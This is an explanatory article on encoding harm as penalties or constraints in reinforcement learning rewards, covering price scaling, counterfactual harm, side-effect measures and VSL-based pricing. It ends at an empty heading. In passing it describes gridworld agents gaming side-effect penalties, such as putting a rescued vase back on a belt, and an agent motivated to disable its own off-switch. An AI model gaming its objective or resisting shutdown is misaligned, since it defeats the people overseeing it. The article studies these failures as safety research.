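# Turning harm into a numerical penalty in reinforcement learning rewards

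## What a harm penalty does to a trained system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by trial and error. The designer supplies a reward function, which gives each action a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's behaviour to maximise the total score. Researchers have used the method to play Go at a superhuman level, control robots and choose what people see on social media.

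Many systems trained by reinforcement learning can hurt people. A delivery vehicle can hit a cyclist, and a factory robot can strike the worker beside it. Training increases a single number, the reward, and nothing outside that number influences the result. To reduce harm, a designer can subtract it from the reward, or set a limit on harm and search only among behaviours that respect the limit. Both methods require someone to quantify harms such as injuries and exhaust fumes. Subtraction also requires deciding how much weight to give harm relative to success at the task.

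### Reward, return and cost

A policy (π) is the system's rule for acting: for each situation it gives the probability of each available action. The reward (r) is the number that arrives after an action. For a delivery vehicle it might be the fee for a completed drop, and zero at every other moment. Training aims at the return, which is the total reward over a whole run of the task. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the target as

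J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E is the average over everything left to chance. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards the further off they are. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%.

Harm gets a number of its own, the cost (c), which records how much harm a step did. Averaging and adding it up in the same way gives a cost return, Jc(π). (In control engineering "cost" often means the whole objective with its sign flipped. Here it means harm alone.)

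### A price or a budget

The simplest way to combine the two records is the penalised reward,

r − λc

in which the price λ says how much reward one unit of harm cancels. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) gives this definition and draws a useful consequence from it. Sums and averages are linear, so the penalised return of any policy is just J(π) − λJc(π), as long as the same discounting applies to both. To know how a policy will score at any price, it's enough to know its expected reward and its expected cost.

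The alternative is to leave the reward unchanged and set a budget d, the most harm a policy may do on average. The problem is then to maximise J(π) subject to Jc(π) ≤ d. This is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it the de facto standard for describing which policies are acceptable. A policy that exceeds the budget is ruled out, however much reward it collects. The budget is also in the same units as the cost, such as collisions per thousand trips, so a regulator or an insurer could understand it.

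OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments, came with an example of the difference between a fixed penalty and a constraint. A self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a fixed penalty, the designer sets the fine before training, and the collision rate depends on that choice. Under a constraint, the designer instead chooses the collision rate, and an algorithm adjusts the fine during training until the car meets that rate.

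Ray and colleagues give another reason for keeping cost separate from reward. A cost function for "do not physically strike a human" stays relevant whatever the robot is building, while the reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next. They also address the objection that constraints may only move the problem, since someone still has to write the cost function and a mistake in it can make the system unsafe. They answer that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. That seems right, but a learned cost can be wrong too.

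### Measuring, adding up, pricing

The designer of a harm penalty must decide how to measure harm, how to add it up over time and across possible outcomes, and how large to make λ, the weight on the penalty.

A designer must measure harm before penalizing it. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two common forms of cost. One is a yes-or-no signal that equals 1 whenever the system is in an unsafe state. The other varies continuously with the distance to the safety boundary. If the boundary is one metre from a pedestrian, the yes-or-no signal is 1 whether a vehicle passes at ten centimetres or ninety.

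The choice of how to aggregate harm is easier to overlook. Ray and colleagues list discounted totals, undiscounted totals and long-run averages as the usual options. A designer can also limit the probability that total harm passes some level, the average harm over the worst outcomes (conditional value at risk), or the expected harm in each state separately. Kushwaha and colleagues add limits that must hold at every step, such as a minimum distance to other cars.

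The choice of discount factor can change the system's behaviour even when the harm measure and the size of the penalty stay the same. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an autonomous car stuck behind an obstacle. If the reward function penalises lack of progress, the total penalty for a long wait can exceed the penalty for a collision, and the car may crash rather than wait. For example, suppose the penalty is 0.1 per step for waiting and 10 for a crash that ends the trip. Without discounting, any wait longer than 100 steps scores worse than crashing at once. With γ = 0.99, even an endless wait adds up to no more than 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so crashing at once never scores better than waiting.

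Discounting happens to help here, but it can also hide harm, since it shrinks the penalty for a collision 500 steps away by the same factor as a fee at that distance. Designers often choose γ for reasons unrelated to harm. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed published reward functions and found that nearly all the papers discounted future reward, which makes deep reinforcement learning work better. They consider undiscounted total reward the correct objective for a task with a definite end, such as a car journey.

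### A delivery vehicle at different prices

Suppose a company trains a delivery vehicle, and training can produce any of three driving styles. Earnings are in euros per trip, and harm is in points on a scale the company has already set. The last four columns give the penalised score, earnings minus λ times harm, for four values of λ.

| Style | Expected earnings | Expected harm | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
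|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Medium | 9 | 1 | 9 | 8.8 | 8 | 4 |
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 10 | 9.2 | 6 | −10 |

Going from medium to fast brings in 1 more euro and does 3 more points of harm, so it raises the score only if the penalty is below 1/3 of a euro per point. Going from slow to medium brings in 3 more euros and does 1 more point of harm, so it raises the score only if the penalty is below 3 euros per point. The fast style therefore scores highest when the penalty is below 1/3, the medium style when it is between 1/3 and 3, and the slow style when it is above 3. At exactly 1/3 or 3, two styles tie.

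Raising the penalty from 0.3 to 0.4 cuts expected harm by three quarters, but raising it further to 2.9, about seven times as much, changes nothing. A designer who tried only 0.5, 1 and 2 could reasonably conclude that the penalty has no effect.

Real training runs show jumps too. *Constrained Policy Optimization (2017)* compared fixed penalty coefficients of 1, 5 and 50 on several simulated tasks. On Ant-Circle, policies trained with a coefficient of 1 collected reward but ran up massive constraint costs, while those trained with a coefficient of 5 kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. A coefficient of 2 or 3 might have produced something in between, but the comparison didn't include those values.

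A real designer can't read the thresholds off a table, as the company in the example can, because the policies don't exist until training has produced them. Ray and colleagues make the general point that a designer can't work out the right trade-off for a penalty from a desired level of safety and check it before running the algorithm.

A budget is easier to use here. With d = 1 the best policy is the medium style, and the designer doesn't need to know that any price between 1/3 and 3 would have produced it. A budget that falls between the harm levels of two styles leads to a mix of them. With d = 2, the best policy drives medium on two trips out of three and fast on the third, which averages 2 points of harm and about 9.33 euros. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise like this. Such a policy keeps to the budget only on average, and the customer's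 neighbours are still exposed to the fast van on the third trip.

Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, works through similar arithmetic for a drone that relays network traffic. Each candidate action has a reward and a delay penalty, both measured relative to what the drone's policy would achieve on average from the same state. Flying to a busy area at high power scores +5.2 on reward and +1.4 on penalty, hovering scores +2.8 and +0.2, and flying to the charger scores +0.7 and −0.5. With a penalty weight of 1, the busy area would have the highest total. With Bista's weight of 4, the totals are −0.4, +2.0 and +2.7, so the charger has the highest. The table nevertheless marks hovering as the selected action and the charger as a "safe fallback". A separate safety check rules out the busy area but doesn't explain why hovering beats the charger, so the choice must depend on some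 further preference that the penalty weight doesn't include.

### Only the ratio matters

Multiplying the whole penalised reward by 100 multiplies every policy's score by 100, so the ranking of policies stays the same, and so does the best policy. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves this in one line from the linearity of averages, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses the fact that scaling a reward function by a positive constant preserves its set of optimal policies.

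The value λ = 2 therefore means nothing without units. In the example as given, it produces medium driving. If an engineer records earnings in cents instead of euros and leaves λ alone, the thresholds become 33⅓ and 300, and λ = 2 produces fast driving. If the engineer keeps euros but records harm in tenths of a point, the thresholds drop to 1/30 and 0.3, and λ = 2 produces slow driving. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the general point in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* that a penalty coefficient "has no meaning on its own", only relative to the objective and the other terms beside it.

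Even careful engineers can run into this problem. If delivery fees double, earnings become 12, 18 and 20, and the thresholds double to 2/3 and 6. A penalty of 0.5 per unit of harm, which used to produce medium driving, now produces fast driving, so harm per trip rises fourfold even though the penalty hasn't changed. OpenAI's car has the same problem, because reckless driving can be worth the fines if the pay per trip is high enough.

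Language model training often includes a further term, with a weight β, that keeps the model close to its starting point. Multiplying the reward alone then changes the balance between the reward and that term. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that the best policy stays the same if β is multiplied by the same factor as the reward.

### A harm left out has a price of zero

With several kinds of harm, the penalised reward becomes r − λ₁c₁ − λ₂c₂ − …, where each harm has its own weight λ. Leaving a harm out of the formula is the same as giving it a weight of zero. If the company leaves harm out of the reward entirely, its van drives fast, which earns 1 euro more per trip but causes 3 more points of harm to the street.

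Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrate this with a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. Such an objective can lead to major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but that penalty won't cover electrical sockets, walls, or anything else that nobody thought to list.

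Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions a harm with zero penalty gets as bad as it can. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, the objective omits some of them, and all of them draw on the same limited resources. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it would free up resources to raise an included attribute, so the objective could still increase and optimisation would not have converged.

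How worrying this is depends on whether avoiding harm and earning reward compete for the same resources. The model fits road space and time well, since a van saves time by leaving cyclists less room. It doesn't fit a harm unrelated to reward, and if the penalty for such a harm is zero, training doesn't favor more or less of it.

### Why harms arrive without numbers

Designers tend to leave a harm out because it doesn't come as a number, as the reward does, and rarely because they think it is harmless. A fee is already an amount of money, but an injury has no natural unit. If the designer counts collisions, one that scratches a bumper counts the same as one that breaks a leg. Exhaust can be measured in grams, but someone still has to work out what a gram does to the people who breathe it. Distress may not show up on any instrument, so someone has to ask people about it. Putting any of these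 harms on the same scale as the fee takes a further judgement, such as the money values that economists estimate for risks to life.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an example from content recommendation. Advertising revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers include revenue and engagement quality in the objective and leave out well-being. As a result, the harms most likely to get a penalty of zero are the ones that are hardest to measure, regardless of their size.

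For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists, pollution and the climate. A designer has to assign a value to each of these and combine them into one number. The people affected care about different things, and values also vary by region, so one set of weights may not suit two cities. As of 2021, Knox and colleagues had found no research on measuring how well such a number matches the interests of the people it affects.

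## Measuring harm: severity, baselines and side effects

To turn an outcome into a penalty, a designer has to decide how bad the outcome is and what to compare it with. Both decisions come before setting the penalty's weight in the reward, and no choice of weight will correct a mistake in either.

### Counting violations

The simplest measure of harm is a count of yes-or-no violations. In Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks, a typical violation is entering a hazardous area. Counts are easy to build and check, and they don't require judging how bad each violation was. But because they ignore severity, they can lead training to favour the more dangerous of two systems.

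Suppose a company tests two versions of its delivery van over 100,000 trips each. Version A scrapes four parked cars. Version B scrapes two parked cars and kills a pedestrian. If the penalty only counts violations, A has four and B has three, so training will favour B if the two earn the same reward before the penalty. Raising the penalty weight λ only widens B's lead. The fix is to give each violation a severity score and add up the scores. Any scale that scores a death more than twice as high as a scrape puts A ahead, so this case doesn't need a precise scale, but a choice between one death and a thousand broken wrists does.

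Physics can supply part of such a scale. In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) trained a simulated tractor-trailer to park. When the vehicle overlaps an obstacle, their cost is the depth of the overlap times 1 + v²/2, where v is the speed in metres per second and v²/2 represents the impact energy. This multiplier is 3 at 2 m/s and 9 at 4 m/s. A version trained on a yes-or-no cost avoided collisions about as reliably as their best version with the graded cost, but it had more severe collisions. The two versions also differed in other ways, so severity scoring may not fully explain the result. Impact energy is also only a proxy for injury, since the formula does not distinguish a wall from a person.

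### Choosing a baseline

A patient who dies in hospital may have died of the disease or of the treatment, and a severity score can't distinguish the two. To tell them apart, the designer needs a baseline, which is the outcome to measure harm against.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues compared baselines in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. The most obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent (the trained system) started work. This works as long as only the agent changes the world. One of their gridworlds is a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. Once the customer eats the dish, the world can't return to its starting state. Under two of the three penalties they tried with this baseline,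 the agent took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it.

The designer can instead compare the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline failed on another belt, where the agent earns a reward for removing a vase that would otherwise be destroyed. Because the vase breaks in the do-nothing world, an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for as long as the vase survives. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

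Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything the agent has done so far. Saving the vase then incurs a penalty only once, and breaking it afterwards doesn't cancel that penalty. But an agent that puts a vase on the belt hasn't broken anything yet, so the algorithm must simulate the next few steps with and without the action to detect the damage.

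Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it receives no penalty, because the crash would have spilled the coffee too. Following the road would be a better baseline, but then someone has to write a default policy for driving, and another for each new task.

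### Comparing people with themselves

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build their measure on a common definition from philosophy: an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Let a be the action, ā the default action, and U the person's utility, a number for how well off they are. If the action leads to outcome y, the harm is

h(a, y) = E[max(0, U(ā, Y\*) − U(a, y))]

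where Y\* is the outcome that the same person would have had under the default. Nobody knows Y\* for certain, so E averages over its possible values, given what actually happened. The max(0, …) drops the cases in which the person would have been worse off under the default. Those cases count separately, as benefits, so one patient's good luck can't cancel another patient's injury.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Out of 100 patients:

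| | Recover with or without it | Saved by it | Killed by it | Die with or without it | Total recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

The second row assumes that treatment 2 is as likely to kill a patient who would have recovered as one who would have died. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. A reward for survival would be the same for both treatments, because 80 patients recover under each. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

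To build this preference into a system, they replace U with U − λh, the same penalised reward with counterfactual harm as the penalty. Here any λ above zero selects treatment 1. The size of λ matters when the more dangerous treatment saves more people. Suppose treatment 2 cured 90% and killed 10%. It would score 0.9 − 0.05λ against 0.8 for treatment 1, so it would win until λ reached 2. Whoever sets λ has to decide whether ten extra survivors per hundred patients justify killing five people who would have lived.

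Avoiding harm in this sense differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has money in the stock market and an AI assistant that can scale her investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return with certainty. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the extra $10. Depending on the size of the penalty, it either rescales the investment or cancels it, because it treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises counterfactual harm never lowers Alice's expected return.

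Richens and colleagues also prove a result about methods that ignore counterfactuals. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Maximising U − λh never selects such an action, for any λ above zero. They then consider every objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome. This includes ordinary reward functions and rewards learned from human feedback. For any such objective, they prove, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make a strictly harmful action optimal, even if the system retrains after the change. (The proof needs at least two alternatives to the default, and a person who cares about the outcome as well as the action.)

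For example, a designer could patch the survival reward by subtracting extra for deaths under treatment 2. If the treatments then swapped effects, so that treatment 1 was the one that killed patients, recovery rates would still be equal and the patch would still penalize treatment 2, so the system would choose treatment 1. The theorem shows only that such a change exists, not how likely it is. If treatments keep working as they did in training, a patched reward may work fine.

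For a more realistic test, Richens and colleagues used a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. They counted a patient as harmed if the patient's symptoms ended up worse than they would have been without the drug. Setting λ to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. They also found that a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average improvement in symptoms by only 2%. These percentages come from the fitted model, and nobody has checked them on patients.

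### Charging only for avoidable harm

Vaskov and colleagues brought counterfactual harm into reinforcement learning to solve a practical problem. Suppose a training run begins with a vehicle already sliding towards a wall, too fast to stop. An algorithm that raises the price of harm until the harm stops will keep raising it for ever, and learning becomes unstable. They therefore charge the learner only for harm beyond what a safe default policy would have caused from the same state:

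charge = max(0, learner's violation − max(0, default's violation))

If the default would have hit the wall with a violation of 3 and the learner hits it with a violation of 5, the penalty is 2. If the learner's violation is 3 or less, there is no penalty.

They tried this on the parking task and on a rover driving round a U-shaped corridor with uncertain grip. The default policy braked as hard as possible, and in the rover task it also steered towards the middle of the corridor. They then ran each trained policy from 20,000 random starting positions. "Stayed safe" in the table is the share of runs without a violation, among those where the default would have had none. "Did harm" is the share of runs in which the policy did worse than the default would have.

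| What training limited | Rover: stayed safe | Rover: did harm | Parking: stayed safe | Parking: did harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, yes or no (an earlier method) | 96% | 6% | 93% | 18% |
| Violations, graded (an earlier method) | 93% | 9% | 90% | 20% |
| Average violation, compared with the default's average | 96% | 6% | 80% | 23% |
| Harm beyond the default, yes or no | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |
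| Harm beyond the default, graded | 96% | 5% | 94% | 11% |

Harm-based versions did best on both tasks, the yes-or-no version on the rover and the graded version on parking. A designer who had picked one in advance would have seen little gain on the other task. Vaskov and colleagues explain why the yes-or-no version had trouble with parking. When a crash is unavoidable, the vehicle does zero harm only if it brakes exactly as hard as the default, which the learner rarely does. A yes-or-no penalty treats braking almost hard enough the same as not braking, so the learner gets little guidance.

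The worst parking results came from requiring the learner to be no worse than the default on average. A policy can meet that requirement by doing better than the default in hopeless situations while crashing in others where braking would have kept everyone safe.

### Individuals hidden in an average

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) opens with a medical example in which the treatment plan with the highest total outcome also harms patients more often. Four patients each get either surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total, 30, but half of those operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the harm rate to a quarter. An algorithm that maximises the total will choose surgery at both stages, even though this raises the total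 by only one.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to subtract λ times the harm rate from the outcome at each step (λ is β in their notation). The harm rate is the probability that a patient in a given condition does worse under the chosen treatment than under a reference treatment. The harm rate is another yes-or-no count, so a slightly worse blood test counts as much as a death. They also give a graded version, which uses the expected size of the loss.

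Li and colleagues tested the harm-rate penalty on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with monthly measurements over five years, though they call the dataset real-world. A policy trained without the penalty had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With the penalty, the harm rate fell to between 6.5% and 13%, depending on λ and on an assumption discussed below, and the outcome fell to between 4.90 and 5.70. These are reductions of 51% to 76% in the harm rate and 6% to 19% in the outcome. They describe the outcome as comparable, which seems generous for a 19% reduction. They estimated the harm rates with the same kind of model that produced the penalty, so an error in the model could affect both.

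### Can anyone measure a counterfactual?

The obvious objection is that nobody ever sees the same patient both treated and untreated. A trial of treatment 2 would show that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients recover. Those figures fit a treatment that kills only patients who would have died anyway, with harm 0, but they also fit one that kills only patients who would have recovered, with harm 0.2. The figure of 0.1 assumes that whether the treatment kills a patient is independent of whether the disease would have. Treatment 1 would produce the same trial results, so we can know that it harms nobody only by understanding how it works.

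Li and colleagues make the missing assumption explicit as a correlation, ρ, between how a patient would do under one treatment and how the same patient would do under the other. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the harm rate is

Φ((r′ − r)/σ), with σ² = s² + s′² − 2ρss′

where r and r′ are the average outcomes under the chosen and reference treatments, s and s′ are their standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the chosen treatment averages 6, the reference averages 5, and both standard deviations are 1. With ρ = 0 the harm rate is 24%. With ρ = 0.5 it is 16%, and with ρ = 0.9 it is about 1%. No amount of data on who received what, and how they did, will determine ρ. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values, and Richens and colleagues derive upper bounds on harm for cases where the causal model is unknown.

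The objection mostly doesn't apply in a simulator. Vaskov and colleagues could replay each moment with the same friction and random noise, but with the default policy driving. The extra simulation and the extra networks they had to train added 5% to training time for the rover and 25% for parking. Counterfactual harm is therefore practical to use as a penalty for systems that train in a simulator, as long as the simulator is accurate. For a system that learns from hospital records, a range is better, because a single number would overstate how precisely the harm is known.

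Another objection is that choosing the default is a value judgement. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who withholds treatment 1 harms nobody. If the default is treatment 1, withholding it causes a harm of 0.3, since 30 patients in 100 die who would have lived. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the default for judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice for judging negligence. Both are sensible, but they lead to different judgements of the same doctor.

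A weak default also makes the penalty too small. The parking vehicle's default only brakes, so the learner gets no penalty for a collision that it could have avoided by swerving. Vaskov and colleagues found runs in which the learned policy stayed safe and the default would not have. They argue that the limited default didn't make their learner less safe, but they designed that default by hand for two simple tasks. They also mention an alternative definition of harm, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, that compares a person's outcome with a default level of utility instead of a default action, though someone still has to choose that level.

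I don't think a designer can escape the judgement by leaving out the baseline, though.

A reward function that deducts points for every death penalizes a hospital for the patients it failed to save as well as those it killed, which amounts to comparing each outcome with perfect health. Writing down the baseline at least lets other people dispute it.

### Harms nobody has listed

Every measure so far requires someone to list the outcomes that matter, so a harm that nobody lists adds no penalty. Side-effect penalties are meant to cover unlisted harms as well. They reduce the agent's reward when it makes something impossible that was possible before, on the theory that most damage does this.

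A crude version charges the agent whenever it can no longer get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so it has the weakness of a violation count. Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how many possibilities the agent has closed off:

d = (1/N) Σ max(0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x))

The sum runs over all N possible states x of the world. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach x from the current state s, from 0 for impossible to 1 for immediate, and s′ is the baseline state. Suppose a gridworld has ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and we ignore travel time. If pushing a box into a corner puts six states permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.6. If pushing it along the wall puts only two out of reach, the penalty is 0.2. In the gridworld that tested this, relative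 reachability led the agent to take a slightly longer path that kept the box out of the corner, while the crude penalty didn't.

Attainable utility preservation, the method in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the most auxiliary reward it could still collect after taking action a in state s. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these values compared with doing nothing (∅):

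r − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

A broken conveyor belt makes many goals harder to achieve, so breaking it incurs a large penalty even if nobody mentioned conveyor belts. The penalty applies to gains in the agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. This discourages the agent from disabling its own off-switch, since staying switched on would greatly increase what it could achieve. Krakovna and colleagues note that the penalty can also discourage improvements that people would welcome.

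Turner and colleagues tested the method on five gridworlds, which featured a box, a person in the way, an off-switch, a vase on a conveyor belt, and a pallet on its way to someone. The full version, which plans ahead with a perfect model of the world, got the best outcome in all five. A version without such a model failed the off-switch test. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests when its baseline was the agent doing nothing from the start. In the box world, five random auxiliary rewards were enough.

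Gridworlds have a few dozen states. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) called avoiding side effects "a large and unsolved problem" and introduced a harder test, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow, move and die. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents on four SafeLife tasks with a penalty based on a single auxiliary reward, and measured how much the agents disturbed green cells that the task reward ignored. Depending on the task, side effects were 28%, 39%, 63% or about 75% of those caused by an agent trained without the penalty. The penalised agent earned more reward than the unpenalised one on two tasks, about the same on one, and less on the other.

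A much simpler penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, prevented more damage on two of the three tasks where the patterns stayed still, though the agent earned less reward. On the task with constantly changing cells, the agent usually earned no reward. Turner and colleagues also found that four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, which they couldn't explain.

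All of these methods still require choosing λ. Breaking a vase and breaking eggs are both irreversible, so the penalty has to be large enough that an agent crossing a room walks around the vase, even if that takes a few seconds longer, and small enough that an agent making an omelette still breaks the eggs. In four of the five gridworlds (all but the one with the vase on a belt), reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the run, after which the agent can't achieve any auxiliary goal. The penalty fraction is then 1 and the total score is 1 − λ, so with λ above 1 the agent never reaches the goal. In SafeLife, the default setting raised λ gradually to 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

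Krakovna and colleagues chose each penalty's weight by trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 in each gridworld and keeping the one that performed best. They judged performance with a hidden score that already included the side effect they wanted to avoid. A designer facing unlisted harms has no such score. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight (λ) and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is safer than starting low, but the designer then has only the agent's usefulness to go by when deciding where to stop.

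The penalties also treat all lost possibilities alike, unless someone weights them differently. Relative reachability averages over states, so an action that kills a person could receive a smaller penalty than one that jams a door and cuts off half the building. Krakovna and colleagues propose weighting the states by how much people value them, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. That would help, but people would then have to judge many of the harms the method was supposed to spare them from listing.

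## Prices taken from valuation studies

Harm is measured in units such as injuries or grams of exhaust, so a designer needs an exchange rate to convert it to money before subtracting it from a delivery fee. Governments face the same problem when they decide whether a crash barrier is worth its cost, and economists have estimated exchange rates for them for about fifty years. A designer can use those estimates to set λ instead of guessing it.

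### How economists price what nobody sells

A shadow price is a value economists assign to something that has no market price. (In optimisation, the term means the reward gained by loosening a limit by one unit.) Economists have three main ways of finding one.

One way to put a price on the risk of death is to look at wages. Suppose two warehouse jobs are alike, except that one has an extra death per 10,000 workers each year and pays $1,000 more a year. Workers who take the riskier job accept $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk, which works out at $10 million per expected death. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists use statistics on large numbers of workers to separate extra pay for danger from extra pay for skill or night shifts. The method assumes that workers know the risks and have other jobs to choose from, which is often doubtful. The same reasoning works for purchases, such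 as safer cars and bike helmets.

Another way to price a harm is to describe a small cut in risk in a survey and ask respondents what they would pay for it. Surveys can cover harms that wages don't reflect, such as the loss of a wetland. But respondents don't actually have to pay, and people find tiny probabilities hard to grasp. Someone may offer $50 to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000 and the same amount to avoid a risk ten times as large.

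Economists can also estimate the damage directly. The social cost of carbon is the damage from one extra ton of carbon dioxide. To estimate it, they run a model of the climate and the economy twice, once with the extra ton and once without, and add up the difference in damage over future years. Much of that damage is far off, so the estimate depends heavily on the discount rate. Damage of $100 a century from now counts as about $14 today at 2% a year and 76 cents at 5%.

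### The value of a statistical life

The most widely used of these prices is the value of a statistical life (VSL). Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* illustrates it with an example. If people will pay an average of $10 each to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 people will together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. The VSL is then $1 million, which is the total they will pay for small reductions in risk, not a price any of them has put on a life.

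The same idea fits in a short formula. Let p be a person's risk of dying this year, w their wealth, and u(w) how well off they are if they live, with death counting as zero. Their expected well-being is (1 − p)u(w). Cutting the risk by a small amount Δp raises it by Δp × u(w). Paying Δw lowers it by (1 − p)u′(w) × Δw, where u′(w) is the benefit of one more dollar. At the most the person would pay, the gain and the loss are equal, so

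VSL = Δw/Δp = u(w) / ((1 − p)u′(w))

Richer people have a higher VSL under this formula, mainly because an extra dollar does less for them.

The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in a version effective from March 2026. The department's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (Gribbin, 2008) gives the department's first figure, from 1993, as $2.5 million. Since 2012 the department has kept the same method and adjusted the result for prices and real incomes. A reward function that still used the 2012 figure would now penalise deaths by about a third too little.

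Some economists prefer to value years of life. Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026) carries the abstract of new estimates by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who uses death rates by industry and occupation to value a year of life at $600,000 to $800,000, at an interest rate of 3%. At $700,000 a year, the life of someone with 40 years left would be valued at about $16 million, and that of someone with 10 years left at about $6 million. A vehicle trained with those values as penalties would take more risks near a care home than near an office. Viscusi also estimates how the value of a year changes with age, which could narrow or widen the gap. With a single VSL for everyone, the penalty would not depend on age.

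### From dollars per death to dollars per kilometre

Suppose a delivery vehicle kills one person per 100 million kilometres, or 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, which is close to the death rate on American roads. At a round $10 million per death, the expected penalty is

10⁻⁸ × $10,000,000 = $0.10 per kilometre

In the penalised reward r − λc, the cost c is the expected number of deaths and the price λ is $14.2 million per death. Both terms are then in dollars. At this price, a one-in-100-million risk of death carries a penalty of about 14 cents.

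The price also applies to single manoeuvres. If overtaking a cyclist now, instead of after the next bend, saves 30 seconds, and a customer's time is worth $20 an hour, the time saved is worth about 17 cents. The vehicle should then overtake before the bend only if doing so adds less than 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ to the chance of killing the cyclist. The US Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* lists a value of travel time as well as the VSL, so a designer can take both values from the same source.

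It's more practical to penalise each manoeuvre for its expected harm than to wait until the vehicle kills someone and subtract $14.2 million then. The average penalty would be the same, but a million simulated kilometres would have only a 1% chance of including a death. If the penalty applied only after a death, training would need about ten billion kilometres to estimate the average to within 10%. Calculating expected harm requires a model of how speed and distance affect the chance of a death. If that model understates the risk by a factor of ten, the effect on training is the same as setting the VSL ten times too low.

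Most crashes don't kill anyone, so a reward also needs prices for injuries, which the department's guidance includes. A designer can use these prices to compare harms more precisely than a rough severity scale allows. For example, a thousand broken wrists are worse than one death if avoiding one broken wrist is worth more than $14,200.

### How researchers priced crashes

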